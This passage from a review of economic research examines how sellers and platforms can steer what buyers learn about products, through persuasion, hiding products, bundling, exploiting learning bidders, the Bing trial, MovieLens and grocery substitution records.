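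The same power can lower the price. A designer who cares about consumers raises all valuations between about 0.06 and 0.27 up to 0.27. The monopolist can then earn as much by selling to nearly everyone at 0.27 as by selling to half of consumers at 0.50, and by assumption it chooses the lower price when profits are equal. People who valued the product highly save money, but those persuaded by the advertising pay more than the product was originally worth to them.

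We could instead measure welfare by the new valuations, as if advertising had really made people like the product more. By that measure, no buyer pays more than the product is worth to them. But the profit-seeking plan raises the price so much that consumer surplus is only about 0.02, compared with 0.125 without advertising. So consumers are worse off under this plan than without advertising, whichever valuations we use.

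Dai and Koh also let the designer control what consumers learn about how well the product suits them. A designer who wants profit tells them nothing and relies on persuasion. A designer who wants to make consumers better off, as measured by their original valuations, gives them partial information and doesn't persuade them.

The model covers a single sale and ends before buyers use the product and find that they overpaid. In the café, each overcharge disappoints the buyer, which makes the next overcharge smaller. The figure of −0.19 therefore applies better to one-off purchases than to weekly ones.

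### Seeing fewer products

Li (2026), in *How to Mismatch Consumers*, shows that restricting what buyers can try can also help them by changing prices. In the model, a platform that knows everyone's tastes commits in advance to which products each buyer will see. Each seller then sets one price for all its customers.

A monopolist whose buyers' valuations are again spread evenly between 0 and 1 charges 0.50. If the platform hides the product from the tenth of buyers who value it between 0.65 and 0.75, a price cut loses the monopolist less revenue from buyers who would have paid more, so it charges 0.45. The other buyers together gain slightly more than the excluded ones lose. The best exclusion policy for consumers raises their surplus from 0.125 to about 0.134. With valuations like these, however, any exclusion that helps consumers as a group reduces total welfare.

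With two competing sellers, the platform can do better by showing some people only the product they like less. Suppose both sellers charge 0.33, and a buyer values one product at 0.75 and the other at 0.39. If the buyer sees both, the seller of the favourite can raise its price by up to 0.36 before losing them. If they see only the other product, they stop buying once its price rises by more than 0.06. The platform does the same with buyers who have the opposite tastes, so each seller keeps as many customers as before but would lose more of them by raising its price.

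In Li's example with two sellers, the best policy for consumers combines this mismatching with some exclusion. It raises consumer surplus by about 41 per cent, after counting the losses of people who get a less suitable product or none. The share of people who buy rises from 83 to 88 per cent. A policy designed to maximise total welfare raises it by about 3 per cent.

The harm disappears mainly because of the assumption that buyers learn their exact value for every product they see, so hiding products can't give them false beliefs about the ones they buy. The result also requires a platform that wants to help buyers, and sellers who can't charge each person a different price. The monopolist in the central model charges each buyer whatever that buyer thinks the bundle is worth, so there is no common price to lower.

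### Buyers who choose what to learn

In *Bundling against Learning*, the buyer can learn only one number of their choice for free, such as the total value of two goods or the difference between their values.

Suppose two goods are each worth 2 on average, and the buyer learns only the difference between their values. Whenever the buyer's estimate for one good rises, their estimate for the other falls by the same amount, so they always value the pair at 4. The seller will offer only the pair, at a price of 4, and the buyer will gain nothing. But a buyer who faces that offer would rather learn what the pair is worth than the difference. If they do, the seller's best price in the paper's example is 3.13, and neither side has a reason to change.

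Unlike the café customer, this buyer chooses not to learn how the goods differ, because comparing them is useless when the seller sells them only as a pair. The buyer keeps some surplus whenever the pair turns out to be worth more than 3.13.

The result depends on neither side committing first. In another example, the values of two goods tend to move in opposite directions. If the seller and buyer choose at the same time, the seller sells only the pair and earns 2.35 on average. If the seller can commit to a menu first, it offers one good alone for 1.90 and the pair for 3.66. That good is cheap enough that the buyer always takes it and investigates only the other, and the seller earns 2.92. So prices alone can steer what buyers learn, even when buyers understand the situation perfectly. Total welfare also rises in this example, though it falls in others.

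### Buyers who follow a learning rule

Computer scientists have studied buyers who know what an item is worth to them but have to learn how the seller behaves. An automated bidding program is in this position. A learning rule has "no regret" if, over many rounds, the buyer does nearly as well as they would have done by sticking to the single best choice throughout. Many no-regret rules are "mean-based", meaning they nearly always pick the option with the highest total score so far.

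Braverman, Mao, Schneider and Weinberg show in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2018) that a seller can exploit a buyer who follows a mean-based rule by changing its terms over time. In their model, the item's value to the buyer varies at random from round to round, and the seller knows only how likely each value is.

Suppose a café customer offers a price each morning and gets a coffee at that price if the offer reaches a secret minimum. The coffee is worth 4 to them on a quarter of mornings, 2 on another quarter and 1 on the other half. With any fixed minimum, the café earns at most 1 per morning on average.

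Now suppose the café sets the minimum at 2 for 100 mornings, then at 1 for 200. On mornings when the coffee is worth 4, the customer starts by bidding 2, which leaves them a profit of 2. After the minimum drops, a bid of 1 would leave a profit of 3. But the bid of 2 has already built up profit over the first 100 mornings, and the total for a bid of 1 catches up only at the end, so the customer goes on paying 2. On mornings when the coffee is worth 2, they pay 2 at first and switch to 1 after the drop. When it is worth 1, they buy only after the drop. If the customer breaks ties in the café's favor, it earns about 350 over the 300 mornings instead of 300.

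The customer has no regret in the technical sense, because no single bid would have earned them more on the mornings when the coffee was worth 4. But if they had bid on those mornings as they did when it was worth 2, their average profit would have risen from 2 to 2.67.

Braverman and colleagues find that the seller's best strategy in ordinary auction formats, where buyers have no reason to bid above their value, is to lower the minimum price over time. In more unusual formats, the seller can take almost everything the item is worth to a mean-based buyer by giving the item away to build up an option's score, then charging heavily for the same option while its score is still ahead. They also construct a no-regret rule against which the seller can do no better than charge the best fixed price every time. Under this rule, the buyer also has no regret about not acting as if their value were lower.

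Later papers look for simpler or more general ways to protect buyers. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) considers a stricter standard called "no swap regret". A buyer meets it if they couldn't have done noticeably better by replacing one of their choices with another every time they made it. An opponent who changes its behaviour over time then does essentially no better than if it had announced its best strategy at the start and stuck to it. *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (Kumar, Schneider and Sivan, 2024) shows that some rules that adjust bids gradually are also safe from this kind of exploitation.

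The buyer in the central model estimates tastes by least squares and, like a mean-based learner, gives old experience as much weight as new. This is harmless when what the buyer is learning about stays the same, as tastes do in that model, but dangerous when the seller can change it.

### Whether the buyer understands the seller

In all these models, whoever controls the offers can affect what buyers pay, but buyers don't always lose. With the same data, a platform will either protect users from products that look better than they are or push those products on them, depending on how long the false impression lasts. The models differ most in what happens when buyers understand why they are getting a particular offer.

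According to Acemoglu and colleagues, a fully rational user could treat an offer of anything but the product that looks most promising as a sign of manipulation. In that equilibrium, the platform can't use its extra information. This protects the user when gloss lasts, but hurts them when gloss is brief, because the platform would have used the information to steer them away from bad products.

In the model of Heidhues and colleagues, a buyer who understands the steering can benefit from it as well as protect themselves. When the intermediary has perfect information about mistakes and many products to choose from, it always picks a product that the buyer greatly overrates. A buyer who knows this can predict the size of the mistake almost exactly and subtract it from their impression of the product. In the middle row of the earlier table, their average gain then rises from 0.28 towards 0.40,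 while the gain of a buyer who doesn't understand falls to zero. But the buyer has to know how large the mistake will be, as well as that someone is steering them, which is a lot to expect of a shopper.

*Bundling against Learning* is less optimistic that understanding the seller protects the buyer. Its buyer correctly anticipates the seller's offers, but the seller still influences what is worth learning. In the work on no-regret rules, by contrast, a buyer with a good enough rule can avoid exploitation without thinking about the seller's motives. In Dai and Koh's model, understanding makes no difference, because advertising changes buyers' valuations whatever they think of it.

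The models also treat choice differently, which makes their results seem to conflict. When gloss lasts, the user is worse off if the platform has more products to pick from. In Li's model, buyers can gain when each of them sees fewer products. Limiting the size of a platform's range would address the first problem without bringing about the second benefit.

None of these papers measures how well real buyers understand what sellers are doing. Heidhues and colleagues argue indirectly that most buyers don't, because firms invest heavily in steering based on buyers' mistakes, which would earn little if most buyers saw through it. They also doubt that experience alone would make buyers suspicious. Someone who compares steered offers with unsteered ones will find the steered ones look better, and may conclude that the platform is good at finding things they like.

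## What controlled experiments show

The models differ on who gains and who loses, but in most of them, trying a product changes what a buyer thinks of it. This is hard to confirm from purchase records, because people who try a product usually differ from people who don't. Experimenters can avoid the problem by deciding at random who tries what. Their experiments mainly test whether exposure changes the buyer's estimates, which is the first step in a claim of harm. They offer less evidence on whether a seller could predict the change or profit from it.

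### Paying people to try Bing

Google handles about 90 per cent of the world's web searches. It may be better than its rivals, but people who have only used Google can't easily tell. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a spring 2024 experiment that tested whether trying Bing, Microsoft's search engine, would change these users' minds.

The researchers recruited Americans from Prolific, a paid panel for online studies. Of these, 2,354 installed a browser extension on their desktop or laptop to record their searches from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. The analysis covers the 1,461 who kept the extension to the end and met other conditions, such as having used one search engine consistently beforehand. About 96 per cent of them used Google, and the researchers randomly divided these Google users into four groups.

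- The control group learned how to change their browser's bookmarks, which has nothing to do with search.
- The active-choice group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and got step-by-step help with setting it.
- The default-change group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. Afterwards they received no further instructions.
- The paid-trial group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks. They then had to choose a default, with the same help as the active-choice group.

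When asked without being offered money, 1.2 per cent of Google users chose Bing, but 58 per cent switched when offered $10 to try it for two weeks. Once the money stopped and they had to choose again, 33 per cent of those who had switched kept Bing.

These two results aren't quite comparable, because people who will leave Google for $10 probably like it less than people who refuse. A fair comparison includes everyone who was offered a paid trial, whether or not they accepted. In the last week of the experiment, Bing's average share of searches was 22 per cent in that group and 2.5 per cent in the active-choice group. Some people may have stayed with Bing because they thought the researchers wanted them to, but that motive seems unlikely to last six weeks. The trial itself best explains most of the difference.

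An offer of $1 raised Bing's share to 31 per cent during the two weeks, while an offer of $25 raised it only to 74 per cent. Many Google users therefore prefer Google only slightly, but a substantial minority prefer it a lot.

The study's 65 Bing users behaved differently. Google's share was 18 per cent among those who only had to choose and 16 per cent among those who were first paid to try Google. Allcott and colleagues infer that Bing users already know what Google is like. This is plausible, but with so few people the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect.

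### Learning, familiarity and forgetting to switch back

Google users who accepted the $10 offer rated the two search engines before and after the trial, on a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to +2 (Bing is a lot better). Their average rating rose from −1.43 to about −0.90, a change of 0.6 standard deviations that closed about a third of the original gap. In a later survey of people who had stayed with Bing, 66 per cent said it was better than they had expected and 57 per cent said they had got accustomed to it (they could give both reasons). The first reason describes learning about a fixed taste, while the second could mean that the taste itself changed or that people had got better at using Bing.

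Familiarity alone can make people like something more. Robert Zajonc described this "mere-exposure effect" in 1968. In his experiments, people rated items such as nonsense words and photographs of strangers' faces more highly when they had seen them more often, even though there was little to learn about a nonsense word. If Bing's rating rose for the same reason, two weeks with any tolerable search engine would have raised that engine's rating too.

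One part of the experiment suggests that familiarity was not the whole explanation. For half of the people with a $10 offer, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page, so that the least relevant came first. These people had the same two weeks to get used to Bing, but their overall rating of it rose by 0.37 less than the others' ratings, which rose by about 0.54. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the results Bing showed them. The reversal also lowered ratings of the links' relevance by somewhat more than an ordinary trial raised them. Before the trial, Google users therefore seem to have expected Bing's results to be nearly as bad as the reversed ones.

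The evidence from people's choices is weaker. Reversing the results lowered Bing's later share by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, but the margin of error includes zero and a fall of 9 points. People who went back to Google had also clicked on Bing's results about as often as those who stayed with Bing. The experiment shows that people judged Bing partly by its quality, but it can't show how much of their later loyalty came from that judgment rather than habit.

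The default-change group adds a third explanation, inertia. Bing's share in this group was 73 per cent during the two paid days and settled at 40 per cent after four weeks, nearly twice the share in the paid-trial group. The paid-trial group had been paid to use Bing for a week and a half longer but, unlike the default-change group, had to choose again at the end. Search records alone would not show why people stayed with Bing. Among those in the default-change group who still used it at the end, 42 per cent said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38 per cent said they wanted to keep it.

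Allcott and colleagues fitted a model of demand to these results and estimate that 34 per cent of people never reconsider their default. They also estimate that the effort of switching hardly matters to people who are paying attention, as it is equivalent to losing less than half a cent.

These figures also give a rough idea of what steering might cost a seller. If Microsoft made the two-week offer to 100 Google users, 58 would take the $10 and about 19 would stay, so each user gained would cost a little over $30. The two-day offer would be cheaper, at about $20 per user gained, because Microsoft would also keep the people who forgot to switch back. Whether either offer pays depends on what a user is worth to Microsoft, which the experiment didn't measure.

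### What different rules would do

In 2024 a US court ruled that Google had acted anticompetitively to protect a monopoly, in a case that involved the agreements that make Google the default on browsers and phones. The researchers used their model to simulate several remedies for the US desktop market, treating Google and Bing as the only choices. The last three rows of the table are benchmarks that no regulator could achieve exactly.

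| Rule | Google's share | Change in consumer surplus, per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | 0 |
| Choice screen on Google's browser, Chrome | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing as the default on every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen on Chrome | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| Everyone knows the true quality of both | 79.7% | +$0.32 |
| Everyone makes an active choice | 89.1% | +$5.47 |
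| No misjudgment, inattention or switching costs | 75.8% | +$5.92 |

A choice screen raises Bing's share by only 1.3 points, because most people who have never tried Bing will pick Google. Making Bing the default everywhere raises it by 39 points, but leaves the inattentive third of Chrome users on Bing, including those who strongly prefer Google. The $73 loss assumes that nobody's preference for Google is worth more than $25 per two weeks. If that limit is $50, the loss is about $110.

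The delayed choice screen lets people try Bing for two weeks and then makes them choose a search engine. It lowers Google's market share by about 15 percentage points and gives the average person a net gain of about 6 cents a year. The researchers assume that people get a new computer, and so a new trial, every six years. On that schedule, two weeks on the wrong search engine costs the average person about 47 cents a year, and better choices afterwards bring about 53 cents. If people replaced their computers every three years, the same calculation would give a loss of about 40 cents.

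The result also depends on why people stay with Bing. Allcott and colleagues reran the simulation assuming that people had formed a habit and learned nothing. Google's share under the delayed choice screen was the same as before. The gain is 12 cents if people can be used to both search engines at once, but there is a loss of $2.30 if getting used to Bing means losing the habit of Google, because people who return to Google have to get used to it again. A regulator couldn't tell from search records alone which of these outcomes a policy had produced.

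The most useful benchmark for judging a seller who profits from buyers' mistakes is the one in which everyone knows the true quality of both search engines. Correcting people's beliefs about Bing would take 9 points of market share from Google but benefit the average person by only 32 cents a year, because the people who would switch hardly care which search engine they use. A mistaken belief can therefore be worth a lot to a seller while costing each buyer almost nothing. Inattention costs consumers far more, and nearly all of that loss falls on users of Microsoft's Edge browser who would prefer Google to Bing, the default.

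The simulations leave out some ways a larger rival might help consumers, such as pushing Google to improve its results or charge advertisers less. The researchers examined one remedy that would improve Bing directly, giving it Google's data on searches and clicks. In a calculation they call speculative, this leaves Google's share unchanged, partly because people who never try Bing wouldn't notice the improvement.

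These results all have several limits. The experiment covered only desktop and laptop computers, and switching may be harder on phones. The participants were younger, richer and better educated than American adults in general, and people who answer surveys for money may be unusually willing to change search engines for $10. Slightly more people dropped out of some groups than others, although those who left had rated the two search engines much like those who stayed. Two weeks may also have been too short for people to finish learning. If they had done only half their learning by then, the delayed choice screen would reduce Google's share to 68 per cent and benefit consumers by about $1 a year.

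The researchers have had ties to both Google and Microsoft. Allcott, Castillo and Musolff used to work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft supplied the Bing data. Gentzkow has consulted for Google in litigation and belonged to a research network that Microsoft funded. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) note in the working paper that at least one of them has disclosed further relationships. The team registered its plan for the main experimental results before collecting the data, which limits how much anyone's sympathies could have shaped those results. The plan offers less protection for the simulations, which depend on many later modeling choices.

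Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) studied London commuters after a strike closed part of the Underground and many had to find another route, without anyone paying them to try it. Some kept the new route when their usual one reopened. Like the Bing trial, this suggests that people settle into habits before they know their best option. Travel times also give an outside check on whether the new route is better. A commuter who keeps it has probably learned something if it is faster, but may have come to like it if it is slower. Nobody chose the closures to influence commuters' later choices, so the study can't show whether steering is profitable.

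### Tastes that players never discovered

People in the Bing trial were paid to overcome their doubts. Delaney and colleagues ran an online game with imaginary fruits that shows which tastes people leave undiscovered without such payment. The software fixed each player's tastes at the start, so players could learn them but not change them.

Players could always buy bread, which was worth 65 points a unit. Ten fruits were worth between 50 and 80 points each. Players saw an estimate of each fruit's value, which could be wrong by up to 25 points for some players and 49 for others. Each fruit was on sale in either a quarter or half of the rounds, on average. The points became money at the end.

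Players were least likely to try fruits that were rarely on sale, had low initial guesses or appeared beside more attractive goods. At any given stage, players were about 11 percentage points more likely to have tried a fruit on sale in half of the rounds than one on sale in a quarter of them. Players with twice the budget were 6.5 points more likely to have tried any given fruit. When the guesses were less reliable, players were more willing to try fruits that looked bad and less willing to try fruits that looked good.

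At the start, players' guesses were right on average. After twenty rounds, players undervalued the fruits they had never tried by an average of about 15 points, the same pessimism about untried goods as in the celeriac story. Google users' low opinion of Bing could have arisen in the same way.

The resulting losses were small. By the twentieth round, 58 per cent of players had tried every fruit that was better than bread, and players earned on average 95 per cent of what they could have earned with full knowledge. Some of the shortfall came from players buying something they knew to be worth less than another good on sale, which they did in about a fifth of all choices. The losses would probably be larger for goods that people can't easily sample, such as homes or jobs.

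The software in this game controlled what players could try, which affected what they learned, though no seller was trying to profit. A shop could use the same method to keep customers from discovering a product, by stocking it rarely. This could work even if the shop couldn't predict how each buyer's estimates would change.

### Recommendations before the trial

A recommender influences what people try, and it may also change their opinion of something before they try it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, studied both effects on MovieLens, a non-commercial website that suggests films but doesn't show them. They followed 1,006 users for about six months in 2021.

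For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films that the site predicted the user would like most. They divided these at random into three sets with similar predicted ratings. The site neither recommended the films in the first set nor asked about them. It asked users what they expected to think of films in the second set, showing only the title and poster. It also asked about films in the third set, and could recommend them as "top picks" on the home page.

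Users watched about 1.2 per cent of the films in the first set. Being asked about a film raised this by 0.2 percentage points, and being eligible for recommendation raised it by a further 1.8 points. These figures cover films that the site showed to the user and the matching films in the other sets. Recommending a film therefore increased viewing much more than briefly reminding users that it existed.

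Aridor and colleagues attribute the difference largely to information, since a recommendation is a sign that the user will like the film. The latest version of the study, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), again finds that information has the stronger effect, especially on less experienced users.

The direct evidence that opinions changed is weaker than this suggests. In the 2022 results, recommendations had no clear average effect on how certain users were about a film or on how closely their expectations matched the site's prediction. There were signs of an effect among users who had been very unsure. For the least certain, the estimates imply that a recommendation reduced uncertainty by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and brought the expected rating about 0.06 points closer to the site's prediction on a five-point scale. The true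 effects may be larger, because the researchers couldn't ask again about a film once a user had been persuaded to watch it.

Recommended films also got more exposure than the others. They appeared in the top row of the home page, where users could click on them for details, while the survey showed a film briefly and without a link. Recommendations raised the chance that a user opened a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from about 1.2 per cent. Some of the apparent effect of information may therefore come from the more prominent and convenient display.

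The experiment can't separate learning from a change in taste after consumption, because it measures people's opinions of films they haven't seen. It does give some evidence on spillovers, since users were more certain about films similar to ones they had already watched, but recommendations of similar films had no such effect. This fits the idea that people learn about a type of film by watching one, though users may also have watched more of the types they already knew well. The experiment doesn't test the more surprising prediction of Della Lena and colleagues that a pleasant surprise from one good can lower the buyer's opinion of another.

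MovieLens also shows how a seller might find out what buyers wrongly believe, which is the second step in the claim of harm. The site asked users about their beliefs, and *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes how a platform can ask about a well-chosen sample of films and predict a user's beliefs about the rest from the answers. A shop that combined such predictions with the later ratings of similar customers could estimate which customers overvalue which products. MovieLens had no reason to exploit this, since it earns nothing from the films people watch. Aridor and colleagues point out that a commercial platform could use the same influence to steer people towards more profitable products. Users might trust such a platform less, but the experiment can't show by how much.

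### Ratings that change the experience

In the café, customers judge each coffee honestly, and their disappointment gradually corrects their mistakes. Displayed ratings could interfere with this. In experiments by Gediminas Adomavicius, Jesse Bockstedt and colleagues, people's own ratings shifted towards the ratings a recommender showed them. Bockstedt warns in Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn’t just be a numbers game* that this creates a feedback loop. The system bases new recommendations on the distorted ratings it collects, which reproduces the error even if nobody intended it.

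Suppose the café puts up a sign rating a coffee at 1.2 when it is worth 1.0 to the customer, and the customer reports a satisfaction of 1.1. The sign may have affected only the report. In that case the customer still feels the full disappointment and learns that the coffee is worth 1.0, while the café collects misleading data. Or the sign may have made the coffee more enjoyable. The customer's estimate will then settle at 1.1, and the café can charge that much without disappointing anyone for as long as the sign is up, which is impossible in the central model.

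As with the olives, whether the customer loses in the second case depends on which taste counts. Ratings can't distinguish the two cases, because a changed report and a changed experience produce the same rating. Researchers could better distinguish them by observing what people later choose when no rating is on display, and how much they will pay for it.

*Beyond the Stars* (2025) reports a large online experiment in which honest ratings made buyers better off when everyone agreed on which products were best, but not when tastes differed. Filtered ratings and algorithmic recommendations restored the benefit.

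### The missing test of bundles

None of these experiments bundled goods in different ways to make it harder for people to tell which one they enjoyed. In the fruit game, players never had to work out a fruit's value for themselves. In the MovieLens and Underground studies, people judged one film or one route at a time.

The Bing trial comes closest, because a search page is a bundle of attributes. The researchers reversed the order of the ordinary links but left the advertisements and other page features alone. People who saw the reversed links also rated these unchanged parts lower than people who saw the normal order did, by 0.26 points for the relevance of advertisements and 0.41 for page features. Ratings of Bing's AI chat and rewards program, which have less to do with the list of links, didn't clearly change.

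The central model would predict this if users knew that the page was worse but couldn't tell which part was to blame. A simpler explanation is that people who are annoyed with a product give it lower ratings on every question about the page. If users had blamed the wrong part, later seeing the same advertisements beside good links should restore their opinion of the advertisements and make them blame the links more, which the simpler explanation doesn't predict.

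A small change to the fruit game would give a more direct test. Suppose two fruits are worth 70 and 50 points, but players start by guessing 60 for each. One group always receives the fruits together and sees only the total of 120, while another receives them one at a time. All players then say what they would pay for each fruit alone. If people learn as Della Lena and colleagues assume, the first group should still offer 60 for each, however many rounds they have played, and the second should offer close to 70 and 50.

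## What purchase records and live platforms show

Experiments can show that trying a product changes a buyer's opinion of it, but most end too soon to show whether a seller would earn money from the change. Purchase records can cover years and include what each product cost the seller. The most direct test of whether steering is profitable uses records from the supermarket chain that Zeyveld studied, which offers a replacement when a product in a pickup order runs out.

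### Twelve million substitutions

Between February 2020 and March 2022, the chain's customers ordered more than a hundred million items for pickup, and about twelve million ran out before a worker could collect them. The average order had 23 items and two substitutions. Customers accepted 87.4 per cent of the substitutes. Zeyveld could link each substitution to what the same customer bought, online and in the shop, from April 2016 to July 2023.

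To find out whether people learn from substitutes, Zeyveld looked at customers who were offered a substitute from a brand they had never bought. Zeyveld matched each of them with a customer who had also never bought that brand and had ordered the same product from the same store in the same week, but collected the order before the product ran out. The table shows the substitute brand's share of each group's later purchases. The last column counts only purchases made inside the store.

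| Product | Matched pairs | Offered the new brand | Not offered it | Gap, in points | Gap in the shop only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 292 | 6.6% | 3.0% | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Frozen french fries | 525 | 8.8% | 4.9% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Flavoured milk | 572 | 5.6% | 3.7% | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| Apple sauce cups | 95 | 13.7% | 11.1% | 2.6 | 7.1 |

The first group includes people who refused the substitute, so the effect on those who ate it is probably somewhat larger. Chance could easily produce the overall gap for apple sauce, which had only 95 pairs, but it would rarely produce gaps as large as those for ice cream and french fries. The groups also differed beforehand. For example, the ice cream customers who avoided the stockout had averaged 30 earlier purchases, against 25 for the others. Zeyveld calls the comparison suggestive, not definitive.

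The last column covers purchases in the shop, which the app's "buy it again" list can't affect, so it helps show whether people were learning or just using the list. The result for french fries still holds there. The gap for flavoured milk disappears and the one for ice cream nearly does, though these comparisons use far fewer customers. The list may therefore explain much of the effect for ice cream, the product in Zeyveld's main profit calculation.

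Zeyveld concludes that shoppers generally learn more about brands than about other features. This is true of ice cream, where the gap is only about 1 point for flavours and for mix-ins such as cookie dough. But the figures for apple sauce and flavoured milk suggest the opposite. Customers who first tried sweetened or unsweetened apple sauce as a substitute later bought that kind 7 points more often than their matches did. The gap was 6 points for flavoured milk with a fat content the customer hadn't tried before. Both gaps are well above those for brands.

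### A simulated year of steering

The store never tried to steer anyone, so Zeyveld estimated a model of demand and used it to simulate what would have happened if it had. In the model, a product's value to a shopper depends on their taste for its brand, its other features, its price, store promotions and chance. Shoppers know their tastes for everything except brands they have never bought. They have an expectation of how much they will like each of those brands, and one purchase reveals their true taste. They accept a substitute if they expect to prefer it to going without.

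Purchase records help separate what shoppers expected of a brand from what they learned by trying it. If some shoppers try a brand early and others take years, their expectations probably differ a lot. If people who first try a brand through a substitution often buy it again, they probably learned a lot from the trial.

The main simulation covers 2,048 stockouts of super-premium ice cream, for which Zeyveld models three brands: Ben & Jerry's, Häagen-Dazs and Halo Top. Each row of the table shows a different way of choosing the substitute. Later profit covers one year, and the last column compares the shopper's total surplus with what they get now.

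| How the store chooses | Accepted | Profit on this trip | Later profit | Change for the shopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's judgment, as now | 81% | $2.19 | $17.16 | 0 |
| Most profitable now, ignoring all customer data | 80% | $2.19 | $17.16 | −$0.84 |
| Most profitable now, given the original order | 90% | $2.47 | $17.16 | +$2.16 |
| Most profitable now, given all customer data | 90% | $2.55 | $17.16 | +$2.56 |
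| Most profitable now and later, given all customer data | 90% | $2.55 | $17.16 | +$2.56 |
| Most profitable later, given all customer data | 54% | $1.51 | $17.16 | −$5.12 |

Later profit is the same to the cent in every row. Even a store that cared only about the future and was willing to lose a dollar today could not raise later profit. Taking learning into account raised expected later profit by five cents or more in only eight of the 2,048 cases.

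Two thirds of the substitutes under the policy in the last row came from brands the shoppers had never bought, and what shoppers learned from trying them raised their later surplus by 12 cents on average. But the shoppers kept this gain, and it was tiny compared with what they lost on the day by getting ice cream they didn't expect to like.

Using customer data to sell more right away was profitable, and with ice cream it also helped shoppers, because they will pay for a substitute they want. With apple sauce, the profit-seeking policies raised the store's profit by about $1.50 per stockout, mostly by offering products with much higher margins, but left shoppers worse off than the workers' choices did. Later profit was again the same under every policy.

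### Reluctance and little learning

Zeyveld gives two reasons why steering fails. Shoppers often refuse brands they don't know, and those who accept learn too little to change what they buy. The ice cream estimates support the second reason. Shoppers' expectations of Ben & Jerry's vary with a standard deviation of 2.8 on the model's scale of satisfaction, but the difference between what a newcomer expects and what they find has a standard deviation of only 0.09. For Häagen-Dazs that difference has a standard deviation of 0.9, and for Halo Top 2.0. The refusals that the future-minded store could otherwise have avoided came most often from offering Ben & Jerry's, the brand newcomers had least to learn about, to shoppers who had only ever bought Häagen-Dazs.

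Zeyveld tested these reasons by changing the model. Forcing shoppers to accept every substitute left later profit unchanged, and so did tripling the amount they learned, unless the store ignored today's profit altogether. Making both changes raised later profit by one cent. The two reasons may be correct, but steering still isn't worthwhile without them, so they can't be the whole explanation.

A rough calculation from the matched customers is less clear-cut. The ice cream customers each made about 21 purchases after the stockout, so a gap of 3.6 points means less than one extra purchase of the new brand. The store earns about 50 cents more per item on its most profitable ice cream brand than on its least profitable. If every extra purchase replaced the least profitable brand with the most profitable, the store would gain just under 40 cents per substitution, spread over a few years. It would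 gain this even if the button, rather than learning, had caused the repeat purchases.

The cost could be smaller than that. Across the ice cream records as a whole, shoppers were about 1 percentage point less likely to accept a brand they had never bought, and another 1.5 points less likely to accept one that differed from the brand they had ordered. At a margin of about $2.80, these refusals would cost the store about 7 cents per offer. On these figures, steering might be slightly profitable.

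The demand model instead predicts that acceptance would fall from 90 to 54 per cent. The two estimates differ partly because workers nearly always stay with the brand the customer ordered, and presumably offer an unfamiliar one only when it looks like a good match. If a store offered unfamiliar brands routinely, customers would refuse them more often than the records show. The store never ran such a policy, so how much more often has to be estimated from the model.

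### Errors that the model leaves out

The model also rules out most of the mistakes that sellers profit from in Della Lena and colleagues' theory. Among shoppers who have never bought Halo Top and expect to value it at 3, some would value it at 5 and others at 1, but Zeyveld assumes that the average is 3. So individuals can be wrong, but the store can never find a group that predictably underrates a brand.

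In the fruit game of Delaney and colleagues, by contrast, players' guesses scattered around fixed values, so low guesses tended to be too low. Least-squares estimates scatter around the truth in the same way. A store could profit by correcting this kind of error in its customers, but Zeyveld's assumption rules out that opportunity in the simulation. Some Google users thought better of Bing after two weeks, which suggests that such errors occur in at least one market.

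The assumption that one purchase teaches a shopper everything about a brand also means that a store can't preserve a regular customer's inflated opinion of it. This assumption seems reasonable for a tub of ice cream. Without either kind of error, steering can pay only by luck, when a shopper happens to like a new brand more than expected and that brand happens to be profitable.

Zeyveld also assumes that shoppers ignore the value of what they might learn. This makes the model easier to compute and suits quick decisions about groceries, but it could bias the result in either direction. Shoppers who valued learning would refuse fewer unfamiliar substitutes, but they would also try more brands without the store's help.

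The model also leaves out habit. It predicts that people will buy the same ice cream on two successive trips 12 per cent of the time, but they actually do so 27 per cent of the time. If accepting a substitute can start a habit, the simulation understates what the store could gain. To fit the model, Zeyveld also had to drop trips on which a shopper bought several different ice creams. These trips accounted for 60 per cent of the super-premium purchases, and the shoppers who made them may be the ones who most enjoy trying things.

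Finally, each substitution is a single product, so shoppers in the model learn clearly what they think of its brand and don't have to work out which part of a bundle they enjoyed. The study is good evidence that one unfamiliar tub rarely changes a store's profits, but it doesn't test zero-surprise bundles or other ways of keeping buyers confused.

### Buyers of the cheapest brand

Even when the average gain from steering is zero, a store can profit from steering a minority of customers. In Zeyveld's earlier draft, *Steering Consumers’ Learning* (2024), which studied granola bars, the store could gain from customers who had only ever bought Sunbelt, a budget brand with low margins. The profitable policy was usually to offer them a mainstream brand, Quaker or Nature Valley. If a customer accepted, the store's profit from that customer over the next year rose by 22 cents, or 1.4 per cent.

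Only 73 per cent of these customers would accept the products the policy offered, compared with 95 per cent for the workers' choices, so the expected gain from learning was about 16 cents. They accounted for 97 of the 2,048 stockouts, so the gain averaged less than a cent across all stockouts. The policy also earned 55 cents more from these customers on the day, because it offered products with higher margins. A store that adopted it would profit mainly from the immediate sale.

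This resembles the discovery case in the theory, since customers switch to Quaker because they turn out to like it. It also shows where to look for profitable steering, namely among people with narrow experience, in categories where brands earn very different margins. Zeyveld suggests that regulators may need to worry less about experience goods than about goods people can judge by inspection. This evidence comes from a handful of cheap foods that people buy often, and it may not apply to a subscription or a phone.

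### Learning at the checkout

Unlike purchase records, clickstreams record each page a shopper opens, so they also show what people nearly bought. *Do I Really Want to Buy This?* (Klein, Walsh and Zhang, 2025) uses seven months of clicks by 1.7 million people looking for smartphones on a large Central Asian website.

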